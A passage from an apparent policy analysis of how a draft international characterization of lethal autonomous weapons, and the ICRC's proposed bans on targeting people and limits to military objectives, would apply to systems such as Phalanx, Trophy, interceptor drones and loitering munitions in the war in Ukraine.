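States could read the phrase broadly, counting any death the engagement causes, including a bystander's. They could also read "in a way" as describing what the weapon does to its target, and count only the deaths of people in or at the target. The broad reading fits the words better, since they don't mention the target's occupants, and the group declined to adopt a test based on a weapon's main purpose. But almost anything that explodes can kill a bystander, so the phrase read broadly would exclude little more than nets, jammers and similar devices. Russia and the United States are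 unlikely to have argued so long for such a small exclusion.

The choice matters most for active protection systems. Trophy shoots at incoming grenades rather than people, but its fragments could kill a soldier walking beside the tank. Trophy is therefore a LAWS on the broad reading but probably not on the narrow one. Phalanx qualifies more easily because it can also shoot at crewed aircraft.

### Whether to leave defences out

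Czechia's argument that defences have very little time to react is strongest for systems like Trophy, which would be useless if a rule required a person to approve each shot. Even so, Czechia asked for a flexible characterization, not a written exemption.

Chile, Norway and others replied that a description prohibits nothing. That is true of paragraph 25, but other paragraphs impose conditions on every system it describes. In the drafts, these conditions included limits on targets, area and duration, as well as timely deactivation. A Phalanx could probably meet most of them, since it defends one ship against a narrow class of fast objects and its crew can switch it off.

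Türkiye was still concerned enough to record a related understanding on 4 September. It said paragraph 36(d) did not prevent a system from performing autonomous functions within limits a person had already authorized, "including for self-protection and navigation". Other states could address Czechia's concern in the same way, by writing rules that defensive systems can meet instead of removing the whole class from the characterization.

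A written exemption would also have to define a defensive weapon, and militaries often use such weapons for other purposes. Russia has fired S-300 air defence missiles at ground targets in Ukraine since 2022. A later version of the Phalanx has an infrared camera that lets it engage helicopters and small boats, which carry people.

An interceptor drone needs even less adaptation. The LITAVR already has a camera, software that follows a target, and 500 grams of explosive, which is enough to kill a person in the open. If a future model could select Shaheds by itself, its owners might retrain the software on pictures of trucks. An exemption for anything sold as an interceptor would then cover a weapon that selects and attacks vehicles.

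It would be safer to exempt particular missions than to exempt a weapon outright. A drone could be exempt while its crew had set it to attack only uncrewed objects in flight, and lose the exemption once they added any target on the ground. American policy similarly exempts certain supervised defences from senior review only if they target equipment and not people. However, outsiders would have to trust the army's account of the drone's settings.

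### Limits based on the target

The ICRC would regulate these weapons mainly through rules on their use. Its August 2026 working paper proposed two additions to the GGE's text. One would prohibit LAWS that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning them. The other addition would restore the rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature, such as tanks.

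The restriction exists because some objects are lawful targets only temporarily. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A munition that recognizes the shape of a bus cannot detect that the bus's status has changed, whereas a missile in flight remains a military objective.

People can lose or gain protection quickly too. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of hitting civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that armed groups would acquire or modify such weapons, and that police forces would use them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a 3 December post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, again made the case for a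 specific ban less than two weeks after the Review Conference ended.

On 31 August, Sri Lanka asked for an unconditional ban on anti-personnel systems. The Holy See wanted to go further and also prohibit autonomous weapons whose use "can be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life". That could rule out an autonomous interceptor above a city, where falling debris may kill someone even though letting a Shahed drone through might kill many more. The ICRC's two proposals avoid this problem because they depend on what the weapon targets. Proportionality would still govern harm to bystanders.

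Under China's proposal to cover only systems designed primarily to kill people, later rules would not have covered an autonomous weapon built to destroy tanks. The ICRC would regulate that weapon and ban autonomous weapons that target people.

The table applies the ICRC's proposals to some of the weapons in this war and to two older ones. The entries are inferences from the wording.

| Weapon and mission | Paragraph 25 | Ban on targeting people | Limit to military objectives by nature |
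|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone sent at a soldier whom the pilot marked | Not a LAWS | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| LITAVR sent at a Shahed that the operator confirmed | Not a LAWS | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Interceptor that selects Shaheds by itself | LAWS if it could kill aircrew, or if bystanders count | Allowed | Allowed |
| Phalanx in automatic mode against missiles | LAWS | Allowed | Allowed |
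| Harpy searching for military radars | LAWS | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hornet, if it selects trucks in an assigned area | LAWS | Allowed | Forbidden for ordinary trucks |
| Autonomous Molniya sent to find a propane tank | LAWS | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Drone searching a zone for infantry | LAWS | Forbidden | Already banned |

Among weapons that count as LAWS, the degree of autonomy doesn't affect the result. A Phalanx passes both tests even though it can complete an entire engagement by itself, while a crude drone that can recognize only a human shape fails.

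The ban would not affect the most common drone attacks on soldiers, in which a pilot chooses the target. It would affect products like ZIR, whose software can detect infantry and search a zone without communications. An army could still use ZIR's search function against tanks, but would have to remove people from the list of targets.

The limit to military objectives by nature would probably restrict both armies more. It would have covered the Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, which a ban on targeting people would not, because the drone was apparently searching for a propane tank. It would also apply to Hornets that select trucks as targets without an operator, at least when the trucks are civilian models that an army has borrowed or bought. Ukraine could still attack those trucks if an operator approved each one, because the exclusion sentence would then exempt the Hornet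 from paragraph 25.
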